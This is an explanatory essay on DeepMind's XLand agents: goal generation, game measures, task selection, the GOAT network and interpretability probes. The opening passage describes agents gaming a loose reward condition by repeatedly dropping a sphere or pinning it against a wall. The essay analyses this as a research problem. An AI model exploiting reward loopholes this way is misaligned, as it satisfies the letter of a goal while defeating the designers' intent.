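Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations on this task. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere into the air and let it drop, earning reward briefly as it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and tried to block its way down. Often the agent trapped the sphere between its body and a wall, then stood still and collected reward for the rest of the episode.

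The fourth-generation agent did not do what the task's name describes. It never stopped the sphere from rolling, and it repeatedly held the sphere to drop it again. Each fall still met the condition, because a sphere in mid-air is not touching any floor or being held. If gravity in XLand is like Earth's, a fall from 1.5 metres lasts about four timesteps and earns about 4 points.

Abel and Ho describe a similar cycle in a runner who rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for slower times, she gets the most reward by alternating between slower and faster runs. XLand has no negative rewards, so a designer cannot penalize the agent for picking up the sphere. The agent just gets no reward while holding it.

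However, the fifth-generation agent's method of trapping the sphere scores higher than dropping it, because trapping earns a point at every timestep. The fourth-generation agent's behaviour therefore reflects limited skill as well as a loose condition, and here the more capable agent came closer to the apparent intention.

Trapping the sphere may not have fully met the designers' intention. In XLand, "hold" refers only to the carrying beam, but in ordinary speech a player who pins a sphere against a wall is also holding it. Trapping is a good solution if the designers banned holding only to rule out carrying the sphere around, but not if they wanted the sphere to stay up without the player's constant help.

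A longer formula could close some of these loopholes. If the slope is white, adding on(purple sphere, white floor) stops the reward for a sphere in mid-air, and the formula then has three atoms, which is within the limits. But a sphere rolling down the slope also touches the white floor. An agent could carry it to the top, let it roll, and collect reward all the way down, perhaps for longer than during a fall.

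Adding not(near(me, purple sphere)) to the original formula instead would rule out trapping the sphere with the player's body, but it would also rule out legitimate blocking and would still reward a long throw once the sphere was more than a metre away.

The formula cannot express that the sphere is not moving. None of the four relations measures speed, and comparing the sphere's position at two moments would require a record of past states. A new atom for "at rest" would exclude steady rolling and most of a fall, but it would be true for an instant when a sphere thrown straight up reaches the top. It would also be true of a sphere pinned against the wall, so the designer would still have to decide whether that counts as holding.

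## How were the goals and games generated?

A program can fill in XLand's goal format at random, but the results are mostly games of one kind. In the simplest method that Stooke and colleagues describe, the program draws six atoms and fills in a matrix with one row for each option and one column for each atom. An entry of 1 puts the atom in the option, −1 puts its negation there, and 0 leaves it out. The two-option goal from the earlier example, about a purple sphere and a yellow one, looks like this:

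| | hold(me, purple sphere) | near(me, yellow sphere) | see(me, opponent) | hold(opponent, yellow sphere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When Stooke and colleagues sampled 1,000 games in this way, none was both fully competitive and balanced, and they found it almost impossible to get a fully competitive game. In such a game, no option in one player's goal can be true at the same time as any option in the other's. Judging by the formulas alone, two options exclude each other only if some atom is plain in one and negated in the other. If each player has three options, all nine pairs must clash, which rarely happens by chance. Agents trained on these games would hardly ever meet an opponent whose goal was the opposite of their own, as in hide and seek.

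### Measuring a game by counting

To control what kind of game they got, Stooke and colleagues needed measures that a program could compute from the formulas alone. They count combinations of true and false for the atoms in a game. Let N be the number of combinations, N₀ the number in which no player earns reward, and N₁ the number in which some players do and others do not. Then:

**exploration difficulty = N₀ / N**

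**competitiveness = N₁ / (N − N₀)**

In one example, a simple navigation game, player 1 has the goal hold(me, yellow sphere) and player 2 has the goal near(me, yellow pyramid).

| Player 1 holds the sphere | Player 2 is near the pyramid | Who earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Player 1 |
| No | Yes | Player 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Neither player earns reward in one of the four combinations, so the exploration difficulty is 1/4. Only one player earns reward in two of the other three, so the competitiveness is 2/3. This is high for players who have no reason to obstruct each other. Any two unrelated single-atom goals give the same result, because the measure counts how often rewards differ, whether or not one player's success prevents the other's.

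In hide and seek, both players' atoms describe whether the seeker sees the hider, so only two combinations of truth values are possible, and each rewards exactly one player. The exploration difficulty is 0 and the competitiveness is 1. A program that treated the atoms as independent would calculate 1/4 and 2/3, as in the navigation game.

The count also depends on which combinations are possible. In XRPS, the game based on rock-paper-scissors, each player can be empty-handed or hold a yellow, purple or black sphere. If a player can hold only one sphere at a time, there are 16 combinations. In four of them, both players are empty-handed or hold the same colour, so neither earns reward and the difficulty is 1/4, as published. The paper also gives 1/4 for capture the cube, but the definition gives 1/2, since neither player earns reward if the cube touches both floors or neither.

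A goal is trivial if every combination satisfies it or none does. The generator discards such goals because all policies earn the same return on them, which leaves nothing to learn. A difficulty of 0 for a whole game is not necessarily a problem. In hide and seek, for example, some player always earns reward, but each player still has to work for it.

### Balance

The third measure, balance, estimates whether a game gives its players an even chance. Opposed goals can still be equally hard. Suppose player 1 wants the black cube near the purple sphere and the yellow cube not near it, while player 2 wants the reverse. The competitiveness is 1, but the formulas show no advantage for either player.

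Stooke and colleagues assume that an object's colour has a negligible effect on how hard a goal is, so they look for a recolouring that makes the goals agree. A recolouring rearranges the colours within each shape, for example by swapping the black and yellow cubes. It has to change one player's goal relative to the other's, because recolouring the whole game consistently doesn't change its competitiveness. Balance is the highest cooperativeness (1 minus competitiveness) that any such recolouring can produce. In the example, swapping black and yellow in player 2's goal makes it identical to player 1's, so the balance is 1.

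The goals in hide and seek involve no objects, so recolouring changes nothing and the definition gives a balance of 0. The published value is 1/3, which is the result if the two "see" atoms are treated as independent. The game is unbalanced by this measure with either value. The measure can be calculated without playing the game, and it ignores the map, the gadgets and the players' skill, all of which can favour one side.

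### Searching for a game with chosen properties

With these measures, the generator can aim for a particular competitiveness and balance. It uses local search, which means that it starts from a random game and improves it through small edits:

1. Fill in a random matrix for each of two goals, with the chosen number of options and atoms.
2. Draw three atoms, then recolour them to get three more. If any of the six coincide, try another recolouring.
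3. Compute the game's competitiveness and balance, and stop if both match their targets.
4. Pick one of the two goals at random and list the possible single edits. An edit can reverse a sign, add an atom, remove an atom, copy an option from the other goal, or copy an option with all its signs reversed.
5. Discard edits that make the game trivial or repeat an option. Make the best remaining edit, unless it moves either value away from its target, in which case stop.
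6. Return to step 3, up to a fixed number of times.

The program runs this search ten times and keeps the game closest to the targets. Some targets are unreachable. For example, no game with one option and one atom per goal has a competitiveness of 0.25 and a balance of 0.75.

The recoloured atoms in step 2 make balanced games easier to find, since changing colours cannot make goals built from unrelated atoms match. Stooke and colleagues state that a suitable recolouring always exists, but an atom such as see(me, opponent) has no colour to change. In step 4, copying an option lowers competitiveness because it gives both players a way to earn reward together. Copying an option with reversed signs raises competitiveness because the copy and the original can never hold at the same time.

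A small example shows how the search proceeds and how it can get stuck. Let A be near(black cube, purple sphere) and B be near(yellow cube, purple sphere). If player 1's goal is A and player 2's is B, the competitiveness is 2/3 and the balance is 1. Adding "not A" to player 2's goal raises the competitiveness to 1, because the players can no longer earn reward at the same time, but lowers the balance to 1/2, because player 2 now has an extra condition to meet.

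If the targets are 1 and 1/2, the search succeeds after one edit. If both targets are 1, it rejects the edit because the balance has moved away from its target. A second edit, adding "not B" to player 1's goal, would restore the balance and produce the fully competitive, balanced game from the previous section. The search can't get there through these two edits because it never accepts a step that makes the result worse, even temporarily. Restarting from other random games gives it more chances to reach the targets.

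For the test games, Stooke and colleagues divided the range of competitiveness and balance into boxes and took the same number of games from each. Within a box, they spread the games evenly over different numbers of options and atoms. The program that proposed training games worked in a similar way. The mix of games was therefore a design choice and doesn't reflect how common each kind is among all possible formulas.

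### Copies and third players

Because the search is slow, the generator also makes new games by recolouring finished ones. The three colours can be rearranged in six ways for each of the three shapes, which gives 216 recolourings, including the one that changes nothing. For example, a game about the black cube and the purple sphere could become one about the yellow cube and the black sphere, with the same options, competitiveness and balance. Hide and seek has no recoloured versions. The program tries random recolourings until it finds a new game, and stops after 100 failures.

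These copies vary what the agent has to recognise, but not the logical structure. To keep test games out of training, the generator therefore rejects their recoloured versions too.

The program makes a three-player game from a two-player one by adding a third goal, which it builds from a random mixture of the first two players' options. For each option, there is a 50 per cent chance that the program reverses all the signs. It then shuffles the goals among the players. It does not search for a target competitiveness or balance in the new game. Competitiveness also has a broader meaning with three players, since a combination that rewards two players and leaves out the third counts as competitive even if those two are cooperating.

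### Distance between goals

Stooke and colleagues wanted a space of games in which small changes to a formula have small effects, so that a search or a training process could move through it gradually. They define the distance between two goals as the share of combinations of true and false relations in which one goal earns reward and the other does not. The distance between two games is the average distance between each player's goals in the two games.

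For example, "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube" give different rewards only when the player holds the sphere away from the cube. That is one of four possible combinations, so the distance is 1/4. Two unrelated single-atom goals are 1/2 apart, and a goal and its exact opposite are 1 apart.

The paper claims that the game space is smooth, meaning that nearby games have similar exploration difficulty and competitiveness. Its first result, that the difficulty of two games never differs by more than the distance between them, is slightly too strong. Suppose both players have the goal "A and B", and an edit shortens player 1's goal to "A". The difficulty falls by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1/2. Player 1's goal moves by 1/4 and player 2's stays the same, so the distance between the games, which is averaged over players, is only 1/8. The proof leaves out this averaging.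 The correct limit for a two-player game is twice the distance, which still rules out sudden jumps in difficulty.

Editing a goal can change competitiveness by at most the distance the goal moves divided by 1 − k, where k is the game's exploration difficulty, which is the same before and after the edit. At a difficulty of 1/4, competitiveness changes by at most 4/3 of the distance. At 0.9 it can change by ten times the distance, because few combinations reward anyone and each one therefore has a larger effect. Stooke and colleagues also made 1,000 edited versions of a single game and found that both measures changed gradually.

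All these measures count every combination of true and false relations as equally likely, although physics makes some combinations rare or impossible. Removing the negated atom from the blue player's goal in capture the cube moves that goal by 1/4, yet the old and new goals differ only when the cube touches both floors at once.

Two goals can also be close by this measure but need very different policies. If a goal has one option of three atoms, adding a second option of three unrelated atoms changes its value in only 7 of 64 combinations of truth values, a distance of about 0.11. But if the old option requires climbing to a distant platform and the new one is within reach, the best policy changes completely. Smoothness in competitiveness and difficulty therefore doesn't guarantee that agents can transfer a skill from one goal to its neighbours.

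Stooke and colleagues acknowledge this problem for exploration. In their puzzle with three cubes in a line, one combination in eight earns reward, but a far smaller share of physical states does, because the cubes are far apart in most arrangements in a large room.

### Choosing tasks during training

A generated game can be well formed and still useless for training. If the agent never earns reward, it has nothing to learn from, and if it already does well, more practice adds little. Stooke and colleagues therefore test each proposed task before the agent trains on it. The agent plays ten episodes, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task has to pass three tests:

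| What the test excludes | Condition for accepting the task | Example thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are too easy | The agent seldom gets a high return | Above 450 in fewer than 10% of episodes |
| Tasks that are too hard | The agent usually beats the random policy | By more than 2 in more than 90% of episodes |
| Tasks that need no skill | The random policy has a low average return | Below 5 |

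With only ten episodes, "fewer than 10%" means none and "more than 90%" means all ten. If the random policy never scores and the agent's returns all lie between 40 and 300, the agent trains on the task. A single return of 500 would rule the task out as too easy, and a single 0 would rule it out as too hard. At these example settings, a task at which the agent succeeds only half the time fails the second test.

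The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so Stooke and colleagues adjusted them through population-based training rather than by hand. In this method, several agents learn in parallel with different settings. Every 100 million timesteps, a program compared the agents on a separate set of tasks. From the third generation on, it compared their normalised scores. An agent's normalised score on a goal is its return divided by the best return that the known agents could achieve on that goal. An agent could replace another if it scored at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and was more than 1 per cent better in total.

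The replacement starts with a copy of the better agent's network, training tasks and thresholds. Each threshold then has a 50 per cent chance of being changed slightly, for example by multiplying or dividing it by 1.2. Settings that produce better agents spread through the population, and nobody has to decide what counts as too hard at each stage.

### Self reward-play

An agent never receives its reward as an input, so it may be earning reward without being sure of it. If it moves an object, it may lose that reward. This discourages new agents from handling objects, which is how they would discover what they can do. Choosing tasks does not fully solve this problem.

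For the first two generations, Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual reward with self reward-play. The agent has to satisfy its goal, then undo it, then satisfy it again, all within the same episode. If rₜ is the ordinary reward at timestep t, the new reward is:

**|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|**

The reward is 1 when the goal changes from false to true or from true to false, and 0 otherwise. An agent whose goal is to be near the purple sphere earns a point when it arrives and another when it leaves. Standing still beside the sphere, which is the best policy under ordinary reward, earns nothing. The discount is set to 0 after each change, so the agent learns to reach each one as a separate target, as fast as possible. The method also doesn't require writing out the opposite goal as a formula, which could be too long for XLand's limits.

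After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91 per cent of the test tasks. Its score at the 10th percentile was only 23 per cent because it had learned to reach rewarding states but not to stay in them. Later generations trained on ordinary reward and learned partly by imitating this agent, so they could start with its ability to explore.

### How much the selection mattered

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. In the first experiment, agents that learned from scratch with both task selection and self reward-play earned some reward on 84 per cent of tasks after 16 billion timesteps. Agents did much worse when either one was removed, and learned nothing useful when both were.

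The second experiment resembled the third generation, with ordinary reward and an earlier agent as a teacher. After 20 billion timesteps, agents without task selection scored about 65 per cent lower at the 10th percentile. This percentile reflects the harder end of the test set, so the figure isn't the loss of reward on a typical task. Replacing population-based training with fixed settings lowered the score by about 20 per cent. Task selection therefore mattered more than population-based training, although these results come from one training system.

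The selected tasks also changed over time in ways nobody had specified. From the third generation on, the co-players became stronger, the games more competitive, and the goals had fewer options. More atoms had to change from their starting values before the agent could earn reward.

An extra option can make a goal easier but never harder, since the agent can ignore it. This probably explains the drift away from "or". As agents improved, goals with several options would have been the first to be rejected as too easy. The generator could produce three-option goals throughout, but the agents trained on them less and less.

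### Choosing goals from large spaces today

Later research still matches tasks to the learner but finds them differently. The closest recent counterpart to XLand's method is ATLAS, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) tested on small grid worlds. Each task is a sequence of steps in a formal notation, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When a program chose tasks and maps independently, only 2.7 per cent of the pairs were solvable. The map often lacked an object that the task required. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost nothing.

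ATLAS looks for pairs of tasks and maps with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's current one. Since the best possible return is unknown, ATLAS uses the highest return seen so far. Regret is low for tasks the agent has mastered and for impossible ones, where no return is ever high. One version of ATLAS then edits both the task and the map in high-regret pairs. This resembles XLand's local search, but the goal is to produce tasks the agent can learn from instead of tasks with a chosen competitiveness and balance.

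Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, limiting tasks to objects on the map. This made 83.4 per cent of pairs solvable, and training on randomly chosen pairs then worked about as well as ATLAS. Much of the benefit of selection in their experiments therefore came from avoiding impossible tasks. XLand's generator can adjust a world so that everything a game mentions is present and accessible, which removes some impossible tasks but not those that are too hard for a beginner.

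The same question arises when developers train language models on reasoning problems. Some methods have the model answer a question several times and learn from the differences between good and bad answers. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that a success rate of 50 per cent gives the strongest learning signal on average. If every attempt has the same result, there are no differences to learn from. With eight attempts, the chance of this is less than 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 66 per cent at a success rate of 95 per cent.

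However, the success rate is not known in advance. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted rate of one half can be misleading, because a predictor that can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones may predict one half for both, so it trains a selector to predict how much the results will vary. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) keeps the tasks whose results have varied most. This works for tasks without randomness, but the results of a coin toss also vary as much as possible, and practice does not improve them.

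An alternative is to measure learning progress, the change in an agent's success rate over time, which is zero both for goals decided by a coin toss and for impossible goals. Stooke and colleagues suggested something similar, using an agent's own past policy as the control instead of the random policy. But running ten trial episodes for each of 25,000 goals would take 250,000 episodes, and the results would soon be out of date.

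Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, reduced the work this takes by training a language model to predict its own success. Their agent, a small model with 248 million parameters, acts in a text world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 per cent are impossible, usually because something necessary is missing. The hardest kind, raising carnivores, makes up 0.1 per cent, or about 25 goals.

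The method has four steps:

1. After each episode, record the goal and whether the agent achieved it.
2. Train a second copy of the language model to predict success from the text of the goal.
3. Compare its current prediction for each goal with that of an older saved version. The size of the difference is the estimated learning progress.
4. Choose goals in proportion to this estimate, with some random choices, which fall to 20 per cent as training goes on.

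The predictor takes the goal as text, so success with one goal also changes its predictions for similar goals. The agent therefore doesn't have to try every goal to find out which are worth practising.

Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a 90 per cent success rate in every category of possible goal. A method that tracked progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals absent from training, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, against 0.53 for the per-goal method. But agents learned faster than with MAGELLAN when experts sorted the goals into categories and grouped the impossible ones separately. Gaven and colleagues caution against extending results from a small model in a controlled text world to real settings.

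Learning progress also has limits, which *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) sets out formally. Progress on one goal can make many others easier, but a measure that looks at each goal separately doesn't count this benefit. Goals the agent has never achieved also all show zero progress, whether they are one step away or hopeless. XLand's three tests have the same limits because they evaluate each task separately and reject every task the agent can't yet do.

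Before training, Pappalardo and colleagues had a language model estimate which goals would help with others and what an agent should master before trying each one. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting. When the only target was to place a furnace, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts with these estimates and in none with learning progress alone. For collecting 64 pieces of wood, the success rates were 17 per cent and 0. Agents that practised only the target failed on every target.

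The advantage was smaller when all 256 goals mattered equally. Agents limited to the game's basic actions learned somewhat faster at first but ended at the same level as those that used learning progress alone. Agents that could call on behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another stayed ahead, with an average success rate of 31.3 per cent against 25.5 per cent.

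## How does the agent read a logical goal and choose between its options?

Stooke and colleagues built the agent's network with three main parts for turning a generated goal, which is a logical formula, into actions. An encoder converts the goal into numbers, a memory keeps track of what the agent has observed, and the goal attention module (GOAT) combines the two. GOAT also estimates how much reward each option would bring, and these estimates influence which option the agent pursues.

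### Encoding the formula

The agent receives the goal as two six-by-six grids of numbers. The first uses 1 for a plain atom, −1 for a negated atom and 0 for an empty place, as in the generator's matrix. The second gives the code of the atom in each place. For example, the option near(me, yellow sphere) and not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere)) has a 1 and a −1 in the first grid and two atom codes in the second.

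The encoder splits each atom into five pieces of information: the relation, and the colour and shape of each of the two entities. "Me" and "opponent" count as special colours. Because "purple" has the same code in every atom, what the network learns about purple objects from one atom can help it interpret others. If each of the 212 atoms had its own arbitrary symbol, the network would have to learn each one separately.

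In outline, the encoder then works upwards from atoms to the goal:

1. It turns each atom, with its sign, into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. It adds up the vectors of the atoms in an option and passes the total through a small neural network. The result represents the option.
3. It adds up the vectors of the options. The result, a vector of 256 numbers, represents the goal.

The order of terms doesn't change a sum, so "A and B" has the same vector as "B and A", and "A or B" the same as "B or A". The agent therefore doesn't have to learn from experience that order is irrelevant. Grouping still matters, because "(A and B) or (C and D)" is a different goal from "(A and C) or (B and D)", even though both contain the same four atoms. A single sum over all four atoms would give both goals the same vector. The small network in step 2 prevents this by transforming each option's total before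 the second addition.

The encoder does not build in any other logical equivalences. For example, "(A and B) or (A and not B)" is true exactly when A is true, but the encoder generally gives the two goals different vectors. The agent has to learn that they call for the same behaviour.

### A memory that does not receive the goal

At each timestep, one part of the network reduces the camera image to 256 numbers. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then combines these numbers with what it has retained from earlier timesteps. The LSTM does not receive the goal, so its record of the episode has to be useful for any goal the agent might have.

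Stooke and colleagues chose this arrangement because GOAT has to estimate how the agent would do if its goal were just one of its options. If the memory depended on the goal, a goal with three options would require four memories, one for the whole goal and one for each option. With a goal-free memory, the LSTM runs once per timestep and only the later stages run four times. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this separation also helped the agent cope when they changed its goal mid-episode.

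The separation is not complete, however, because the goal affects what the agent does, and its actions affect what the camera shows. If an agent has spent a minute following a yellow sphere, its memory contains a lot of information about yellow spheres.

A memory without a goal might also retain the wrong things. To guard against this, Stooke and colleagues added an atom predictor, a small network that takes the memory's output and the code of an atom and estimates the probability p that the atom is currently true. It does this for each atom in the goal. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers, and the predictor incurs a penalty:

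**penalty = −log(p) if the atom is true, and −log(1 − p) if it is false**

When an atom is true, the penalty is about 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 2.3 for 0.1. Reducing this penalty changes both the LSTM and the predictor, so the LSTM's memory comes to hold information about what is near, visible or held. In tests, the simulator doesn't provide the atoms' true values, but GOAT still receives the predictions.

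The predictor gives the network more detailed feedback than reward does. An option with three atoms gives a reward of 0 whether none or two of them are true, but the predictor's penalty measures the network's error on each atom separately.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that this "feels like cheating" and would be impossible with a sufficiently expressive goal language. In XLand, the simulator already evaluates the atoms to compute the reward, so providing the answers takes no extra computation. Outside a simulator, no such list of true and false statements is available. But a richer language does not always rule out a predictor. Formulas in temporal logic, for example, still contain atoms that are true or false at each moment. Stooke and colleagues do not report training an agent without the predictor, so we don't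 know how much the agent's learning depended on it.

### Value consistency

Let V(g) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve with goal g when the world, the co-players and their goals stay the same. GOAT's design relies on the fact that adding an option to g never lowers V(g). The reward is the maximum over the options, so the best policy for the old goal would earn at least as much under the new one if it behaved the same way.

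Adding an atom to an option can lower V(g) or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. In each state, an option's value is the minimum over its atoms, so an extra atom never increases the reward. For example, "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube" cannot be worth more than "hold the purple sphere".

Stooke and colleagues call this property value consistency, but the second half of their theorem reverses a condition. It sets an upper limit on V(g) using a goal whose options have at least as many atoms as those of g, when it should be at most as many. The proof in the appendix repeats the error. This does not affect the network, which relies only on the first half.

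A goal is worth at least as much as its best single option, and it can be worth more because the agent can switch between options. Suppose an agent earns reward for being near the purple sphere or near the yellow one. A co-player keeps moving the spheres, so the purple one is within reach only in the first half of the episode and the yellow one only in the second. Each option alone is worth at most 450 points, but an agent that switches spheres halfway through can earn nearly 900.

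Switching cannot add more than this. The reward at any timestep is never greater than the number of options that hold, so a goal is worth at most the sum of its options' separate values. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the options of g, then:

**maxᵢ V(gᵢ) ≤ V(g) ≤ Σᵢ V(gᵢ)**

### How GOAT chooses

These inequalities apply to the best possible policies. A real agent may do worse with "A or B" than with A alone, for example by hesitating between the two. If its network correctly estimates a return of 300 from option 1 alone but only 200 from the whole goal, the agent should act as if option 1 were its only goal.

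GOAT makes this comparison at every timestep. For a goal with three options, it considers four candidates, the whole goal and each option on its own:

1. For each candidate, GOAT uses attention to draw relevant information from the memory. Attention is a method of weighting stored information by how well it matches a query. The query here consists of the candidate's vector and the atom predictions. The result is a vector called a hidden state.
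2. From each hidden state, GOAT estimates the return the agent would get if it pursued that candidate until the end of the episode.
3. GOAT mixes the hidden states, giving more weight to candidates with higher estimates.
4. A final network turns the mixture into settings for the six controls.

If vᵢ is the estimate for candidate i, its weight in the mixture is:

**wᵢ = exp(vᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / 0.1)**

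The estimates are on a rescaled range rather than in points. If the estimate is 1.0 for the whole goal, 1.2 for option 1 and 0.8 for each of the other two options, option 1 gets about 85 per cent of the weight, the whole goal gets about 12 per cent, and the other two options get less than 2 per cent each. If all four estimates were equal, each candidate would get a quarter of the weight.

The paper's main text describes a sharper rule, in which the agent switches to an option's hidden state if and only if that option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's. According to the appendix, the trained agents used the gradual rule, so an agent can act on a blend of two options with similar estimates.

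Training also moves the whole goal's hidden state and estimate towards those of the mixture. In the example, this would bring the whole goal's estimate closer to option 1's. Stooke and colleagues regard this as a small improvement to the policy because they assume that similar hidden states lead to similar actions.

The estimates for single options have a weaker basis than the estimate for the whole goal, because none of the training losses that Stooke and colleagues list compares an option's estimate with the return from pursuing only that option. However, GOAT uses the same weights for all candidates, and the agents also trained on single-option goals, so the network can apply what it learned from those. Another weakness is that favouring the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to favour overestimates.

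Only during training, one part of the network receives the latest reward as an input, which speeds up learning. This part makes a separate estimate of future return for the learning algorithm to use. Another loss keeps this estimate close to GOAT's own.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA, the 2023 agent, uses the same kind of goal encoder, but the description of its network includes no GOAT module. AdA's goals have only one relation each, so it has no options to compare.

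### Does GOAT improve performance?

DeepMind reported that agents with GOAT learned more generally capable policies. In the second removal experiment described in the previous section, Stooke and colleagues had already taken out population-based training. When they also replaced GOAT with a simpler architecture, the 10th-percentile score fell by about a further 30 per cent.

This is a large drop, but the experiment tested GOAT only without population-based training, so the effect in the full method could be larger or smaller. The experiment also replaced the whole architecture, so it does not separate the benefit of comparing options from the benefit of using the goal to search the memory. Searching the memory this way could help even when the goal has only one option.

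Stooke and colleagues also checked whether the trained agent's estimates were consistent. For goals with two or three options, the estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as the estimate for every option about 90 per cent of the time. The estimates therefore seldom contradicted one another, but they could still be inaccurate. A network that gave every candidate the same estimate, for example, would always be consistent. Inconsistent estimates could also be accurate, because an agent that handles alternatives badly might do better with a single option than with the whole goal.

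### The agent that saw a yellow sphere

One episode shows how the estimates can change during play. The agent's goal had three options of one atom each, including these two:

- Option 1: near(black pyramid, yellow sphere)
- Option 3: on(black pyramid, orange floor)

At the start, the agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor, but the yellow sphere was behind the agent. The estimate for the whole goal was closest to the estimate for option 3. The agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. After 19 timesteps, or about 2.5 seconds, the yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for option 1 rose sharply, and the estimate for the whole goal rose with it. The agent then took the pyramid to the sphere instead and kept both in view.

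Stooke and colleagues present this as a hint that the agent intentionally chooses which option to pursue. The LessWrong essay argues that the switch is much less impressive, because the designers built "or" into the network. GOAT processes each option separately and compares the results, so the agent did not have to discover that a goal can have alternatives. The essayist adds, in a reply to a comment, that it makes sense to say the agent receives goals, but not that it receives them in language.

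This objection is fair about the structure of the choice, which the designers built in, but the agent had to learn the estimates. It had to learn from images that holding a pyramid and seeing a sphere make option 1 a good prospect. The built-in structure also limits GOAT to goals that are already lists of options, so formulas with a different structure, such as those of temporal logic, need a different network.

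A single chosen episode is also weak evidence of how often the agent switches well. The timing suggests the new estimate made the agent change direction, but the sphere's appearance changed the memory and the atom predictions at the same time, and those changes could also have redirected the agent.

### What the network's activity reveals

To find out what information the agent's network encodes, Stooke and colleagues examined the activity of the memory, the goal encoder and GOAT. They used a Kohonen network, which summarises a large set of data with a smaller set of reference points. Each data point was the activity of one part of the agent's network at one timestep, and they arranged 900 reference points in a disc. The method moves the reference points towards the data so that neighbours on the disc come to represent similar activity. Each data point then belongs to the cluster of its nearest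 reference point.

The main text gives the sample size as 30,000 episodes, but the appendix gives 3,000. The smaller figure matches the appendix's total of 180,000 states, with 60 timesteps taken from each episode. Each cluster has 200 states on average.

The next step was to see whether a state's cluster indicates some property of the state, such as whether the player is holding an object. For each cluster, Stooke and colleagues calculated the share of states with the property and predicted "yes" if this share was above a cut-off. They measured success by balanced accuracy:

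**balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" cases identified + share of "no" cases identified)**

Balanced accuracy prevents a property from looking easy to detect just because it is common. If an agent earns reward in 90 per cent of states, always answering "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. Stooke and colleagues counted a property as present if the balanced accuracy was at least 80 per cent. This threshold is a convention, and they chose the cut-off that gave the best result without reporting a check on separate data.

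The memory and GOAT's output both indicated whether it was early in the episode and whether the player was holding an object. The goal encoder indicated neither, but it did indicate whether the goal had one option or several. GOAT's output lacked this information, which suggests that the later stages do not need it.

The goal encoder also distinguished between states one atom away from reward and states further away. This distinction may partly reflect the length of the formula, because a player with a single-atom goal can never be more than one atom away.

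This analysis also produced the earlier finding that the network's activity indicates whether the goal is currently true, even though it doesn't receive reward as an input. However, the agent's behaviour may have made this easier to detect. If agents usually stand still once they reach their goal, a cluster of states with little movement will also be a cluster of rewarded states.

In two further tests, the agent's internal activity indicated whether both the goal was true and the atom predictor was right about every atom in the option that made it true, but not whether the predictor was right about every atom in the whole goal. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent's understanding is good but focused mainly on the option it is pursuing.

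The second test does not establish this. The appendix defines the tested property as all the predictions being correct, which is different from any particular atom being true. The network could encode the truth of most atoms in the other options and still fail the test if its activity didn't reveal when it had made a mistake. A more direct test would compare the predictor's accuracy for atoms inside and outside the option the agent is pursuing, but the paper does not report those accuracies.

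Negative results are also weaker evidence than positive ones with this method. The clusters form without any information about the properties, so a property shows up only if it matches the broad patterns in the activity, which makes a positive result more convincing. But a network can encode a property in finer patterns that the clusters miss and that a classifier trained to look for it might detect.

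### Encoding information and using it

Even a positive result does not show that the agent uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, makes this point about probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activity. The information a probe detects may be left over from earlier processing, and later stages may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in a model that gives truthful or deceptive answers to factual questions. The researchers altered the features that a probe relied on, and the results suggested that many of these features reflected the model's behaviour without causing it.

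*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a more recent study of whether reinforcement learning agents track a hidden state, includes checks that the XLand analysis lacks. It tests probes on data not used to train them and measures how much they improve on always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the probe 90 per cent, the probe has closed half of the gap to perfect accuracy. The study also tests a probe on random play, to separate what the network encodes from the effects of the agent's own behaviour. Finally, it shifts the network's activity in the direction that the probe associates with a different state and checks whether the agent's action changes as expected. It compares this with a shift of the same size in a random direction.

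*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did something similar with an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers used probes to find how the agent's network represented its planned routes, then altered the network's activity to make the agent follow a different route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the agent's own route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route. Randomly generated probes worked in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, which shows that the representations influence what the agent does.

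A comparable experiment in XLand would alter the agent's internal activity to indicate that the goal is true when it is false, and see whether the agent stops moving objects. An experiment on the choice between options could be simpler, because GOAT gives each candidate an explicit numerical weight. In the episode with the yellow sphere, one could hold these weights at their values from just before the sphere appeared. If the agent still carried the pyramid to the sphere, the comparison of options would not be necessary for the switch.

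## Did agents generalise to held-out goals and games?

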